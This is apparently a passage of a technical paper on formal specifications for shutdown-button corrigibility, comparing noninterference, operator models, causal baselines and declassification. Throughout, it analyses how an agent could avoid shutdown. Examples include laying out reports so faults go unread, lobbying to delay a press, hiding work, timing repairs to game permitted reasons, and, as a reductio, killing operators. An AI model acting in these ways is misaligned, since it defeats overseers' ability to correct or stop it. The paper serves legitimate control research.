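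In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper call a system closed if its state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour depends on interaction with an environment. An agent's program is an open system because its code does not determine when someone will press the button. The program, its environment and its operator together form a closed system. An inspector can assess halting from the program alone, but must consider the whole closed system to assess the program's influence on the button.

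### The button as a free input

If the model contains only the program, the button is a free input. After any history, it may or may not be pressed, and nothing in the model determines which. Such a model suits the requirement to halt, and the proof that the looping agent meets that requirement used only the code. Soares and colleagues remark that it is straightforward to program simple agents to shut down at the press of a button.

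Influence on the button cannot arise in this model. Each of First, Last and Switch now has eight runs, because each combination of f and g occurs once with a press and once without. Two runs can therefore have the same f and different presses, so all three programs fail button noninterference as literally stated. But that difference comes from outside the program, so the condition should treat the press as an outside circumstance, like f, and compare only runs that share both. It then requires that runs with the same f and the same presses have the same presses, which is true of every program. The condition could instead require that the same presses be possible for both values of g. Every program meets this too, because the press is a free input and can take any value whatever g is.

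Soares and colleagues list four options that make shutdown difficult once an agent is capable enough to consider them. The agent could disable its shutdown code, physically prevent a press, manipulate the programmers into not pressing, or construct new agents without buttons. Checking the code against a free button can catch the first option, and also the last if "off" covers the new agents. Preventing a press and manipulating the programmers cannot happen in the model, which assumes that every press gets through. In a real machine, that assumption depends on hardware and people, so the code cannot guarantee it.

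### The button as the operator's response

In Soares and colleagues' model, the button press is a response, because the agent's first action can change the probability of a press. Carey and Everitt describe a causal chain in which the agent's first decision affects the human's request, which affects the agent's second decision, which affects whether the system shuts down. Obedience concerns the chain from the request onwards, and influence concerns the link from the first decision to the request, which a free button removes.

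Modeling the operator requires a description of how they respond. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, represent each user, human or program, by a strategy, which is a function from everything the user has seen and done so far to their next input. Because the strategy is separate from the code, one can keep the program fixed and vary the user.

The running example has three possible notes: no fault, fault first and fault last. If operators read the whole note and respond to each kind in a fixed way, there are 2³ = 8 possible operators. The table shows how each one responds to Switch when the work has a fault. When the work has no fault, Switch sends the same note for both values of g, so each operator responds the same way to both.

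| Notes that lead to a press | f = 1, g = 0 (fault first) | f = 1, g = 1 (fault last) | Button noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no press | no press | holds |
| fault first | press | no press | fails |
| fault last | no press | press | fails |
| fault first, fault last | press | press | holds |
| no fault | no press | no press | holds |
| no fault, fault first | press | no press | fails |
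| no fault, fault last | no press | press | fails |
| all three | press | press | holds |

Switch passes with the four operators who treat "fault first" and "fault last" alike and fails with the other four. First and Last pass with all eight because neither program's note depends on g.

A test that examines only the code must return a single verdict on Switch, but the right verdict depends on the operator. Button manipulation is therefore not an invariant of code. A pass also does not mean that the oversight is useful. Switch passes with four operators, but only the one who presses the button for any reported fault is useful. Of the others, one never presses it, one always presses it, and one presses it only when the work is sound.

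Changing the operator affects halting differently. The intact programs satisfy HALT(1) with all eight operators. Last without its halting routine and the version of Switch that ignores the button when g = 1 pass only with the two operators who press neither for a fault-free note nor for a fault at the bottom. The operator who always presses is enough to expose both defects. But neither that operator nor anyone else who presses at a time fixed in advance can ever reveal influence, because nothing the program does affects their presses. A free button is equivalent to the collection of all such operators, so it reveals every failure to halt but no influence.

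Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a longer example in which an agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and subtracts 2 after that. An electric car always adds 1. In each time step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby. A parameter sets how many time steps one round of lobbying moves the button press. Holtman uses it to represent the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in its constraints, and the ability of people and institutions to resist.

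When the parameter is 0, the agent does not lobby and the button is pressed after six steps. When it is 0.1, the agent lobbies once and the button is pressed after seven. Ignoring discounting, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, to lobby, and gains one more step of building petrol cars worth 20 instead of electric cars worth 10. In both simulations it obeys the button by switching to electric cars as soon as it is pressed, but it influences the public only when lobbying can have an effect.

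### Programs that pass with every operator

In *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) say that a partial program robustly satisfies a property if it satisfies the property whatever context it is linked with. A context is the rest of the code, including hostile code. They distinguish it from the external environment, which enters the model only as events such as user input. A free button is an event of that kind, whereas an operator who responds to the agent acts as a context.

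The same approach gives a version of non-influence that depends on the program and on what operators can see, but not on who they are. One case is a deterministic program whose button stays down once pressed, with operators who respond only to what they have observed.

**Theorem.** The program satisfies button noninterference with every operator if and only if, for each value of f, what the operator can observe while the button is up does not depend on g.

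1. Suppose the observations are the same. At the first step, the operator has seen the same thing in both runs, so they respond in the same way. If they do not press, the next observation is the same again, and the argument repeats. The press therefore comes at the same step in both runs or in neither.
2. Suppose the observations differ for some f, and consider the first step at which they do. One possible operator waits for that step and presses only on seeing what the program shows when g = 0. The button goes down in one run and stays up in the other, so the program fails with that operator.

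The theorem is new, but its condition on observations is close to O'Neill and colleagues' definition of noninterference for interactive programs. Their definition requires that the public user's possible observations stay the same no matter which secret strategy another user follows.

If the button is the operator's only input, no operator gives the program any input before the first press, so one can simply leave the button unpressed and compare what the program shows for g = 0 and g = 1. An operator who can also ask questions is harder to cover, because they may choose each question based on earlier answers. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, prove that for deterministic programs it is enough to try every fixed sequence of inputs. Operators who toss coins need no separate check because one can treat all the coins as tossed before the run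 begins, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes.

Testing a program on fixed sequences of inputs is not enough if the program makes unpredictable choices. Clark and Hunt give an example, due to David Sands, of a web site that is supposed never to send Alice's credit card number to Bob. The site encrypts the number with a random key and shows Alice the result as a "special offer" code. If she later enters the code to claim her discount, the site decrypts it and sends Bob her number. For any fixed sequence of inputs from Alice, Bob could receive any value, so the site passes the fixed-sequence test. It fails if the test lets Alice's inputs depend on what the site has shown her. An agent could influence its operator in the same way, through a colleague who can see g and unknowingly passes it on.

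The theorem also depends on what "observe" includes. O'Neill and colleagues assume that users cannot tell how long a program takes, though they explain how to add a clock to the model. A version of First that took longer to write its note when g = 1 would pass with operators who see only the text, but fail with an operator who has a clock and presses the button when a note is late.

The operator must also have no other source of information about g. If they could look it up in a separate record, one possible operator would press the button exactly when g = 1, and even a program that did nothing would fail. Abate and colleagues face a similar problem with hostile contexts, which can perform the forbidden act themselves. One of their remedies is to record whether the program or the context caused each event, and to judge the program only by the events it caused.

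### When the operator sees more than the note

Notes are easy to keep independent of g, but most agents also do things that people can see. Suppose the operator in the example can also see the agent's workbench. The bench looks busy when g = 1, because the agent continues its unfinished task while the operator is deciding, and idle when g = 0. With three possible notes and two possible bench states, the operator might see any of six combinations, so there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic operators.

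First passes with only 16 of the 64 operators. These operators treat a busy and an idle bench alike both when the note lists no fault and when it lists a fault first, and each condition halves the number of operators. Switch also passes with 16, though not the same 16. Requiring a program to pass with all 64 would reject both programs, even though First does nothing worse than work where the operator can see it. With the eight operators who ignore the bench, First still passes in all eight cases and Switch in four.

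First could pass with all 64 by waiting to work on its task until the operator has decided. In the example, this only delays the task. But if the operator may press at any time, the decision is never over and the agent never gets to its task, which conflicts with the requirement that it otherwise pursue its goals. The agent could also work out of sight, or look busy when it has nothing to do. Either would satisfy the theorem, but few operators would want an agent that did so.

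The difficulty grows with the agent's effects on the world. In Holtman's story, people decide to stop petrol production after discovering that the cars have unexpected disadvantages, so the factory's ordinary output affects the button even without lobbying. If a private setting determined which cars the factory built, the agent could pass with every possible public only by hiding the cars. Holtman's model uses a single transition function, which gives the probability of each next state of the world, to cover people, their institutions and the weather, so it doesn't separate the public from the rest of the world.

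The strict requirement is more practical when applied to one component of the agent. If a routine writes notes from f alone, without access to g, its notes meet the requirement with every operator. Whether the visible work should count against the agent then depends on which influence is permitted.

### Isolating the button

Engineers can also leave the agent unchanged and restrict its access to the button or the people who press it. Holtman observes that physical isolation is often easy for limited systems. For example, a self-driving car can have an emergency off switch that its actuators cannot damage or keep people from using. Isolation helps make the free-input model true, because a press will get through. It does not prevent the agent from influencing the decision to press, and Holtman's factory agent delays the press of its button without touching it. Isolation also becomes hard when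 an agent can build or take control of new actuators, which Holtman thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do.

Organisational isolation limits what reaches the person who decides. Suppose a clerk reads each note to the end and tells the operator only whether it reports a fault. The operator can no longer distinguish "fault first" from "fault last", so only four of the eight ways of responding remain, and these are exactly the four with which Switch passes. But the clerk is now part of the route to the button, and a clerk who skims the notes brings the problem back. A short program could do the clerk's job, and its code would be much easier to check than a person's reading habits.

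A stricter arrangement keeps the agent's notes out of the decision. An inspector examines the work and decides whether to press the button based on f alone. All three programs then satisfy button noninterference with any inspector who responds in a fixed way. However, the inspector has to put in the effort of finding faults, which the note was meant to save. If the agent can also make a fault in the work harder to spot, and does so only when g = 1, it has a new way to influence whether the button is pressed.

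Soares and colleagues advise against relying on barriers of this kind and would rather remove the agent's incentive to manipulate its programmers. If the incentive remains and the programmers only block particular channels, an agent smarter than its designers might find a way around them. This argument is strongest for agents that search for ways to affect the button. Switch does not search, and neither of its two layouts works on a clerk who reads to the end.

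However, removing the incentive does not remove the influence. An agent built on causal indifference plans as if its button were a free input, but a real operator still reads the agent's notes. Although the agent has no reason to choose Switch's layouts to avoid a press, it might adopt them for another reason, and the presses would then depend on g as before. Carey and Everitt also point out that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

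### A property relative to a person

Carey and Everitt's own notion of control, shutdown instructability, requires the agent to be obedient, to ensure that the human is vigilant, and to be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. They call shutdown instructability "a joint property of the agent and human", which an agent has only relative to a particular person and interaction. The human's habits matter most for vigilance. Someone who starts paying less attention may stop being vigilant even though the agent hasn't changed, and someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant with any agent.

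An engineer could reasonably object that a property of the program together with its operator is a poor design target. A company may supply one program to thousands of operators, who tire, change shifts and learn from experience. A certificate that names one operator is of little use once that person leaves. A supplier could also blame every failure on the customer's staff, or pass the test by specifying an operator who ignores everything the agent does. Requiring non-influence for every operator avoids these problems, but it rejects First because First works in the operator's view.

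The specification can also cover a class of operators, between one person and everyone, by listing the differences they ignore. The proof of the theorem still applies. A program passes with every operator in the class exactly when, for each value of f, what it shows for g = 0 and for g = 1 differs only in the listed ways. Once the list is fixed, the programmer can again check the code against a condition. Thorstad already makes the shutdown problem relative to circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, and the class of operators can be specified as one of them.

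Carey and Everitt also use an intermediate class, made up of the changes in what the human wants and how the human behaves that preserve vigilance. They call an agent non-obstructive under a change if letting it operate is still at least as good for the human, in expectation, as shutting it down. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in this class. The result does not cover people who stop paying attention after they change their minds.

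Vigilance is hard to specify because its definition refers to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that with access to that function, one could simply build an agent to maximise it. Specifying a class of operators for button noninterference requires only facts about behaviour that experiments can investigate, such as whether moving a fault to the bottom of a note changes who presses the button. Order swayed the readers in Epstein and Li's experiment, so it would be risky to assume that real operators treat "fault first" and "fault last" alike. If they don't, an operator model that assumes they do is wrong, and a proof that Switch is safe with that class of operators does not apply to them.

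## Which runs are compared with which

If the operator reads only the first line, nobody will press Last's button, however bad the work is. Last still satisfies button noninterference, because its two runs with f = 1 have the same button history. The condition compares a program's runs with each other, so it cannot detect a program that manipulates its operator in the same way every time.

Such a constant manipulator can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose Switch runs inside an agent with an open-ended task, so g is always 1. Then only two of its four runs can occur, and the button stays up in both. The same code now satisfies button noninterference, even though the agent puts every fault at the bottom instead of only some of them.

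*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a study of AI systems that change what people want, points out that any claim of influence needs a baseline. For the button, one can vary the agent's private setting, replace the whole program, or change only a single action. These comparisons use different runs and can lead to different conclusions about whether the same program manipulates the button.

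### Varying the private setting

Button noninterference compares runs with different values of the private setting g. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that conditions of this form are causal claims. They wanted to find out how websites use information about visitors, for example whether a search changes the advertisements that Google shows later. Outsiders cannot read Google's code, so they have to experiment.

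In their proof, Tschantz and colleagues translate a system into a structural equation model. Some variables in the model get their values from outside, according to a probability distribution, and an equation computes each of the others. X has an effect on Y, with Z held at z, if interventions that set X to two different values give Y different probability distributions. They show that a system has interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of public inputs, the secret inputs have an effect on the public outputs.

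The programs and the operator in the running example are deterministic, so a program satisfies button noninterference exactly when g has no causal effect on the button for either value of f. Noninterference allows other causes to affect the button. Last's note affects it, since the operator would press the button if the note listed the fault first. Tschantz and colleagues use a similar constant system in another proof. For any outputs an outsider has observed, some system would have produced them regardless of its inputs, and that system has noninterference. Last serves the same purpose for Switch, because it reproduces Switch's runs with g = 1 without using g.

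One could try to detect Last by widening the private setting to include the agent's goal. Suppose a company trains some agents to want something that a shutdown would prevent (h = 1) and others to want nothing of the kind (h = 0), and the training produces Last in the first group and First in the second. If h counts as a private setting, the system containing both groups' runs violates button noninterference. But this comparison requires training the other agents or predicting what training would have produced. It also fails to detect Last if training produces Last for every goal, perhaps because all the sample notes put faults at the bottom.

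### Comparing two programs

Another way to catch Last is to compare it with a baseline program, which involves two systems. Clarkson and Schneider discuss policies on sets of systems, such as diversity, which requires several systems to do the same job with different implementations. They observe that any such policy can be modelled as a hyperproperty of one system, the product of all the systems in the set. Here that product combines Last with the baseline, whereas a doubled program combines a program with itself.

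If the two halves of a product run agree on f and g, they must also agree on the button's position in every state. The product of Last and First has sixteen runs. The halves agree on f and g in four of these, and the two with f = 1 violate the requirement. Swapping the program and the baseline only swaps the halves, so the number of violations stays the same. Last therefore influences the button relative to First, and First influences it relative to Last. The choice of baseline, rather than the runs, determines which program is judged the manipulator and which the standard.

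An inspector can check this requirement on each run of the product separately, so it is a trace property of the product. If the baseline and the operator are fixed and deterministic, it is also a trace property of the original program. With First as the baseline and the one-line operator, the requirement is that the operator presses the button exactly when the work has a fault, which an inspector can check on a single log that records f and the button.

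Like TOP, the requirement that faults go on the first line, this rule excludes Last, so it is not equivalent to button noninterference. The rule also depends on the operator. If the operator reads only the last line, they never press the button when First runs, and the rule becomes "the operator never presses". So non-influence is a hyperproperty and not a trace property when it means that g makes no difference, but it can be an ordinary trace property when it means agreement with a known, deterministic baseline.

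The two requirements are connected. Call a baseline blind if its button presses don't depend on g. It follows from the definitions that a program satisfies button noninterference exactly when it matches some blind baseline:

1. If the program satisfies the condition, it is itself blind, and it matches itself.
2. If the program matches a blind baseline, its presses depend on g no more than the baseline's do, so it satisfies the condition.

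Last passes because it can serve as its own baseline. Switch fails because it differs from every blind baseline in at least one run. People who disagree about the right baseline can therefore still agree that Switch influences the button, provided they agree that the baseline should ignore g. A pass shows much less, because the program may match a terrible blind baseline.

### Changing one action

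A structural causal model allows a finer comparison, in which only the note changes. In the version that Carey and Everitt use, background variables have a probability distribution, and a function computes each of the other variables. The agent's policy supplies the functions for its decisions, and the model supplies the rest. The values of the background variables then determine all the others, and an intervention does not change those background values.

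In the example, f and g are background variables, the layout of the note is the agent's decision, and the operator's rule determines whether the button is pressed. Last's policy is to put any fault last. If f = 1, the intervention do(layout = fault first) produces a press. This shows that Last's layout affects whether the button is pressed, which no comparison among Last's own runs could show. But First's layout affects it too, since do(layout = fault last) removes the press. We still need a default layout to say which of the two layouts changed the outcome.

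Holding the background fixed is important when the operator acts partly by chance. Suppose the operator is alert half the time and reads the whole note, and is tired the other half and reads only the first line. When Last reports a fault, the alert operator presses the button and the tired one doesn't. The difference between these two runs comes from tiredness, not from the note. If tiredness is held fixed, changing the layout affects only whether the tired operator presses. So when there is a fault, the probability is 1/2 that the operator doesn't press but would have pressed if the fault had been on the first line.

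Comparing only probabilities can miss such a difference. Suppose the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to read only the first line or only the last. If there is a fault, either layout leads to a press with probability 1/2, so the layout has no effect in the sense that Tschantz and colleagues use. Yet for either result of the toss, moving the fault to the other line changes whether the operator presses the button. With this operator, Switch satisfies a probabilistic version of noninterference, which compares only the chances of a press, but violates button noninterference if the coin counts as an outside circumstance, like f.

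The probabilistic verdict has some merit, because an agent that cannot see the coin cannot use the layout to make a press less likely. If it could see the coin, it could always put the fault on the line that the operator skips, and its influence would then also show up in the probabilities.

Some definitions include the default from the start. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove agents' incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part will develop the way it would under a default action. Suppose the button is the delicate part. If the default is to list faults first, the agent plans as if the button will be pressed whenever there is a fault, but if the default is to list them last, it plans as if the button will never be pressed.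 Causal indifference needs no default layout because it stipulates whether the button is pressed, but it is a way to design an agent, not a test for influence.

### Runs that the program never produces

Last has no run in which it lists a fault first, so anyone who uses such a run in a formal requirement has to specify where it comes from.

Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) face this problem in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* when they look for the cause of a violation. They start with runs that together violate a hyperproperty and search for a minimal set of inputs whose reversal would remove the violation. The two runs of Switch with f = 1 are an easy case. Reversing g in either run gives a run of Switch identical to the other, so each of the two settings of g is a cause by itself.

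Coenen and colleagues' own example is harder. A system responds to a secret input at the first step or, if there is none, to one at the second. In the run they examine, the secret input is on at both steps, and the first input prevents the second from having any effect. Removing only the first input lets the second take effect, so the violation remains, even though the second input played no part in the original violation. They therefore remove the first input and also reset one later output to its value in the actual run. The violation then disappears, which identifies the first input as the cause. But the original system has no transition that produces this run.

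A counterfactual automaton is a chain of copies of the system, with one copy for each step of the actual run. Extra inputs let an execution move to a state in which chosen outputs have the same values as in the actual run and the others follow the system's usual rules.

This automaton would not help with Last, because it resets outputs only to values from the actual runs, and Last never lists a fault first. A more permissive extension would give Last an extra input that can override the layout. The extended program has the missing run, and it violates button noninterference if the override counts as a private setting. The extension turns the intervention on the layout into a comparison within one larger system, but it doesn't single out Last, because First also violates the condition when extended in the same way. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel et al., 2024) describes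 counterfactual causality in general as a hyperproperty.

Missing runs can also come from a logic of "would have" statements. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) extends the philosopher David Lewis's account of such statements to infinite runs. On Lewis's account, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds exactly when either A is true in no run under consideration, or B is true in some run with A and in every other run with A that is at least as close to the actual run. The user has to choose which runs to consider and how to measure closeness.

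Take the statement "if the first line had reported the fault, the operator would have pressed", evaluated at a run of Last with f = 1. The result depends on which runs are under consideration:

- With only the runs of Last, the statement is true, but only because no run has the fault on the first line. "The operator would not have pressed" is true for the same reason.
- With every combination of note and press, the statement is false if closeness takes the button into account. The closest run with the fault on the first line leaves the button up, as it was in the actual run.
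- With every layout but only the presses that the operator's rule produces, the statement is true for the right reason.

The operator model is therefore needed here too, to exclude runs in which the operator reads about a fault and does nothing.

There may also be no closest run. Suppose a version of Last sends a note about faulty work every week and has a separate layout setting for each week of an infinite run. All the settings are "fault last", but suppose they had changed permanently to "fault first" at some point. The later the change, the closer the run is to the actual one, and a later change is always possible. Under Lewis's definition, it is still true that the operator would have pressed eventually, because the operator presses no matter when the change comes. But it is false that the operator would have pressed within the first year, because runs in which the change comes after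 the first year are closer than runs in which it comes earlier.

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines such statements with statements about what each party knows. In its example, a job applicant who gets no offer should know of some change to the application that might have led to one. Of two hiring systems with the same runs, only the one that lets the applicant see the recruiter's preferences after the decision meets this requirement. Software can check such requirements automatically for finite systems.

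This approach suggests a requirement that Last would fail. Whenever the work has a fault and no press comes, the operator must know that another layout would have led to a press. If the other remarks give no hint, an operator who reads only Last's first line cannot tell whether the work has a fault. Without a fault, no layout would have led to a press, so the operator doesn't know that one would have. Switch fails for the same reason when g = 1. First passes because the operator presses whenever there is a fault. The requirement names no baseline program, but it depends on the assumption that a fault without a press needs explaining and a press without a fault doesn't.

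### Choosing a baseline

The table shows how the verdict on each of the three programs depends on the baseline when f = 1 and the operator reads only the first line. When f = 0, the operator never presses the button, so the programs do not differ from any of these baselines.

| Baseline | Press when f = 1? | First differs | Last differs | Switch differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | no | always | never | when g = 0 |
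| Faithful reporter that lists faults first | yes | never | always | when g = 1 |
| Last, as the previous version | no | always | never | when g = 0 |
| Switch, as the previous version | only when g = 0 | when g = 1 | when g = 0 | never |

**No agent.** Without an agent, this operator gets no note and never presses the button. Compared with that run, Last looks blameless, and First seems to interfere with the button by reporting faults. It is also unclear what the operator would judge, because the agent does the work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish an agent that was never deployed from one that is present but does nothing, because an agent's presence alone can influence the environment. For example, an operator who expects a note might press the button when none arrives.

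**A default action.** Researchers who penalise agents for side effects have tried several defaults, the simplest of which is the world's starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that comparing the world with this state also penalises changes the agent did not cause, which leads the agent to interfere with them. The button starts in the up position, so every press would count as a change and the agent would have a reason to prevent it.

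Another default is for the agent to have done nothing since the start. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had done nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that, under this default, an agent that has already had an impact should reverse it as far as possible, however much harm that does. An agent with a shutdown button might report a fault because its task requires a report, and then talk the operator out of pressing the button because the operator would not have pressed it if the agent had stayed silent.

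A stepwise default avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. In the running example, however, the note goes out one step before the press, so the operator already has it and doing nothing at the time of the press would make no difference. The stepwise comparison therefore detects no influence in any of the three programs. Predicting the later consequences of each action repairs this, but the verdicts are then the same as in the "no note" row.

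Inaction may not be safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. They suggest using expert knowledge to design a safe default, but say this can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

The default can also be random. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares a recommender's effect on its users with the effect of recommending items at random. The paper treats the effects of random recommendations as safe and flags large departures from them for investigation, accepting that some will be harmless.

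The baseline here is a program that tosses a coin to choose the layout, so the operator presses half the time when f = 1. If g is equally likely to be 0 or 1, Switch also gets a press half the time when f = 1. Comparing only the frequency of presses for each f would therefore pass Switch and fail First and Last, the opposite of the result under button noninterference. If the comparison treats g = 0 and g = 1 separately, all three programs differ from the baseline.

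**A faithful reporter.** Under this baseline, Last is a manipulator and First is not, which is probably what most people would expect. But "faithful" cannot just mean "faults first", because Last would be the better reporter for someone who reads only the last line. It could instead mean that the report leads the operator to decide as they would with full knowledge of the work. In the example, that presumably means pressing the button for any fault. In a real case, the designer would have to know what a fully informed operator would do, and a designer who knew that would have less need for an operator.

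**The previous version** is the easiest baseline to use because it already exists and engineers can run it with the same inputs. It helps show what an update changed. But any faults in the old program become part of the baseline. If the previous version is Last, an identical copy passes, while a corrected version, which lists faults first, fails. If it is Switch, a program passes only if it manipulates the operator in the same cases. Small permitted differences could also add up over many versions.

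*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to methods that use such baselines because they ignore what people want their own preferences to become. A recommender may change someone's tastes in ways they welcome. Similarly, a version of Last that persuaded its operator to read notes to the end would change what happens to the button relative to the original, and many operators would be glad of the change.

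Carey and Everitt compare the agent's continued operation with its shutdown, so they don't need a baseline program. They call a human vigilant if the human stops the agent whenever the available information favours doing so. They write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information.

Last appears to be a counterexample if "available" means what the operator reads. Suppose half of all work has a fault, and letting the agent continue is worth 3 to the operator if the work is sound and −1 if it is faulty, while shutting it down is worth 0. Last's first line contains no information about faults, so letting the agent continue has an expected value of 1. An operator who never presses the button therefore counts as vigilant, and Last passes. If the unread lines also count as available, letting the agent continue after a note with a fault at the bottom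 has an expected value of −1, so the same operator is not vigilant and Last fails.

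## Influence, manipulation and the attempt to manipulate

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids an agent to *try* to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Comparing runs that differ only in something about the agent reveals influence, which is a difference in what happens to the button, but not whether the agent was trying to bring that difference about. Manipulation is influence by improper means, so an agent can influence its button through honest work without manipulating anyone. Whether an agent is attempting to manipulate its operator depends on what the agent is aiming at, and the attempt can fail.

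### Influence through good work

Button noninterference rules out some agents that nobody would want to change. One example is a fourth program, Repair, paired with the operator who reads only the first line. When the work has a fault and the agent's own task is finished (g = 0), Repair has time to fix the fault and truthfully reports that none remains. When its own task is unfinished (g = 1), it has no time to spare, so it leaves the fault and reports it on the first line. If the work starts out faulty, the operator presses the button when g = 1 but not when g = 0, so Repair violates button noninterference, as Switch does. Yet the operator always gets an honest, readable report and shuts the agent down exactly when the finished work is faulty.

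A rule requiring agents to keep the probability of a button press constant would be even worse. One commenter on Thornley's theorems pointed out that a competent agent ought to lower that probability, ideally to zero, by giving people no reason to want it off. An agent that had to keep the probability constant might stir up fears about AI to offset the goodwill it earned. It might even kill the operators, whose reactions disturb the probability most, and let a random device control the button. If the device's random outputs count as outside circumstances, this agent could also satisfy button noninterference, since those outputs don't depend on g.

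Thornley agreed that the probability should not stay constant in every situation. The first theorem concerns only what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. In such a state, the agent can choose Leave, Prevent or Cause, and only two things can happen next. Either the button goes down and the agent shuts down at once, or the button stays up and the agent keeps running. The action changes only the chances of these two outcomes, so given either outcome, each possible future is equally likely whichever action the agent took.

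In such a state, an agent cannot change the chance of a press as a side effect of doing a better job. Repair's decision to fix a fault does not fit this description because it changes the work, and killing the operators does not fit it either. Switch's choice of layout nearly does, since the order of the lines affects the press and very little else. But most of what a useful agent does affects both its work and its operator's opinion of it, so a specification has to define which effects on the operator are acceptable.

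### Permitted reasons for a press

Security researchers met the same difficulty with secrets. A password checker has to reveal whether a password is correct, but noninterference forbids this. Their remedy is declassification, the deliberate release of some secret information. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, write such a policy for a system that receives a password in its first state and reveals in the next whether it is correct. Like observational determinism, the policy requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, but only if the runs also agree on whether the password is correct.

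For the button, the proviso can refer to a list of things that may legitimately move the operator. Write L(t[i]) for the values of the listed things in state i of run t. The resulting condition is new, but its form comes from the password policy:

- **Permitted influence only:** for all runs t and t′ of the system and every i, if f is the same in t and t′, and L(t[j]) = L(t′[j]) for every j ≤ i, then the button has the same position in t[i] and t′[i].

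If the list is empty, the condition is button noninterference. If the list's only entry is the faults remaining in the work, Repair passes because its two runs with f = 1 differ in that entry before the operator decides, and the condition then allows the button press to differ too. Switch still fails because both of its runs with f = 1 leave the same fault in the work.

The words "for every j ≤ i" prevent a later event from excusing an earlier press. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* describes the same pattern for secrets.

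According to this 2026 paper, the runs of a noninterfering program always look alike, whereas the runs of a program with declassification must look alike only until it releases a secret. A version of Switch might hide the fault when g = 1, avoid the button press, and only then repair the work. Its two runs with f = 1 would eventually differ in a listed respect, but not while the operator was deciding, so the program would fail.

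The condition remains a 2-safety hyperproperty because only a difference in the listed things up to the moment when the buttons differ can excuse the difference in the buttons. Two finite logs can therefore prove a violation by showing that the listed things agreed up to that moment. If a later difference could also serve as an excuse, no finite pair of logs could prove a violation, because such a difference might still occur after the logs end.

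Which programs pass depends on what the list includes. If it includes the full text of the note, Switch passes, and so does every program whose operator responds in a fixed way to notes alone. If it includes the statements in the note but not their order, Switch fails, but a program that leaves the fault out whenever g = 1 passes. If it includes only the faults in the work, that program fails, but so does an agent that searches less thoroughly when it is busy and honestly reports the little it found. If it includes what the agent knows, that agent passes, but an agent with something to lose could then avoid a press by deliberately not looking for faults.

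Even a good list of permitted reasons can be abused. In *Declassification* (2009), Sabelfeld and Sands describe the main worry about deliberately releasing secrets as whether an attacker can compromise the release mechanism and extract more than intended. Similarly, if the quality of the work is a permitted reason, an agent with a shutdown button can save up its repairs and make one each time the operator is about to press the button.

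Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information is released, who releases it and where in the system this happens. For a shutdown button, the hardest part may be deciding who writes the list of permitted releases. The agent must not write it, because it could add the layout of its notes. The operators know best what they care about, but the agent may have shaped their judgment. Developers can write the list in advance, but they will have to guess what operators would consider fair.

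Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives a reason to expect a long list. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on human preferences. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user is not. Thornley cites this complexity as a reason not to rely on training agents to dislike resistance. A specification for one component can have a shorter list, and for a routine that only writes notes, the list may contain only "the faults it received".

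### Vigilance instead of a list

Carey and Everitt consider whether the operator decides well, instead of using a list of reasons. Their vigilance condition requires the operator to request shutdown when it is needed, but also allows unnecessary requests. An agent can therefore frighten its operator into pressing the button for no reason without violating the condition.

Even Switch can pass if only the first line counts as available information. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for Last, that letting the agent continue is worth 3 when the work is sound and −1 when it is faulty, that shutdown is worth 0, and that f and g are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. An operator who sees no fault in the first line should then believe the work is sound with probability 2/3. Continuing is worth 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 on average, so the operator is right not to press. When the first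 line does report a fault, continuing is worth −1 and the operator presses. The operator is therefore vigilant in every case, even though the agent's unfinished task determines whether the operator presses.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definitions still allow some manipulation. A cautious agent that ensures vigilance could still influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it does enough good to compensate. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. The human is still better off letting it continue, so vigilance does not require a shutdown request. An agent could also manipulate someone into being vigilant.

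The requirement of caution is meant to close another loophole, in which an agent makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would do serious harm. Even a vigilant human might then not ask for shutdown. The list of permitted reasons to keep an agent running has the same weakness, since usefulness is presumably one of them.

Both approaches put human judgment into the specification, but the list requires less of it. Someone can write "faults in the work" without deciding how bad each fault is, whereas vigilance requires a value for every outcome. However, vigilance gives some assurance that the operator's decision is good, while a program can satisfy the list condition even if the operator never presses the button.

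### When manipulation pays
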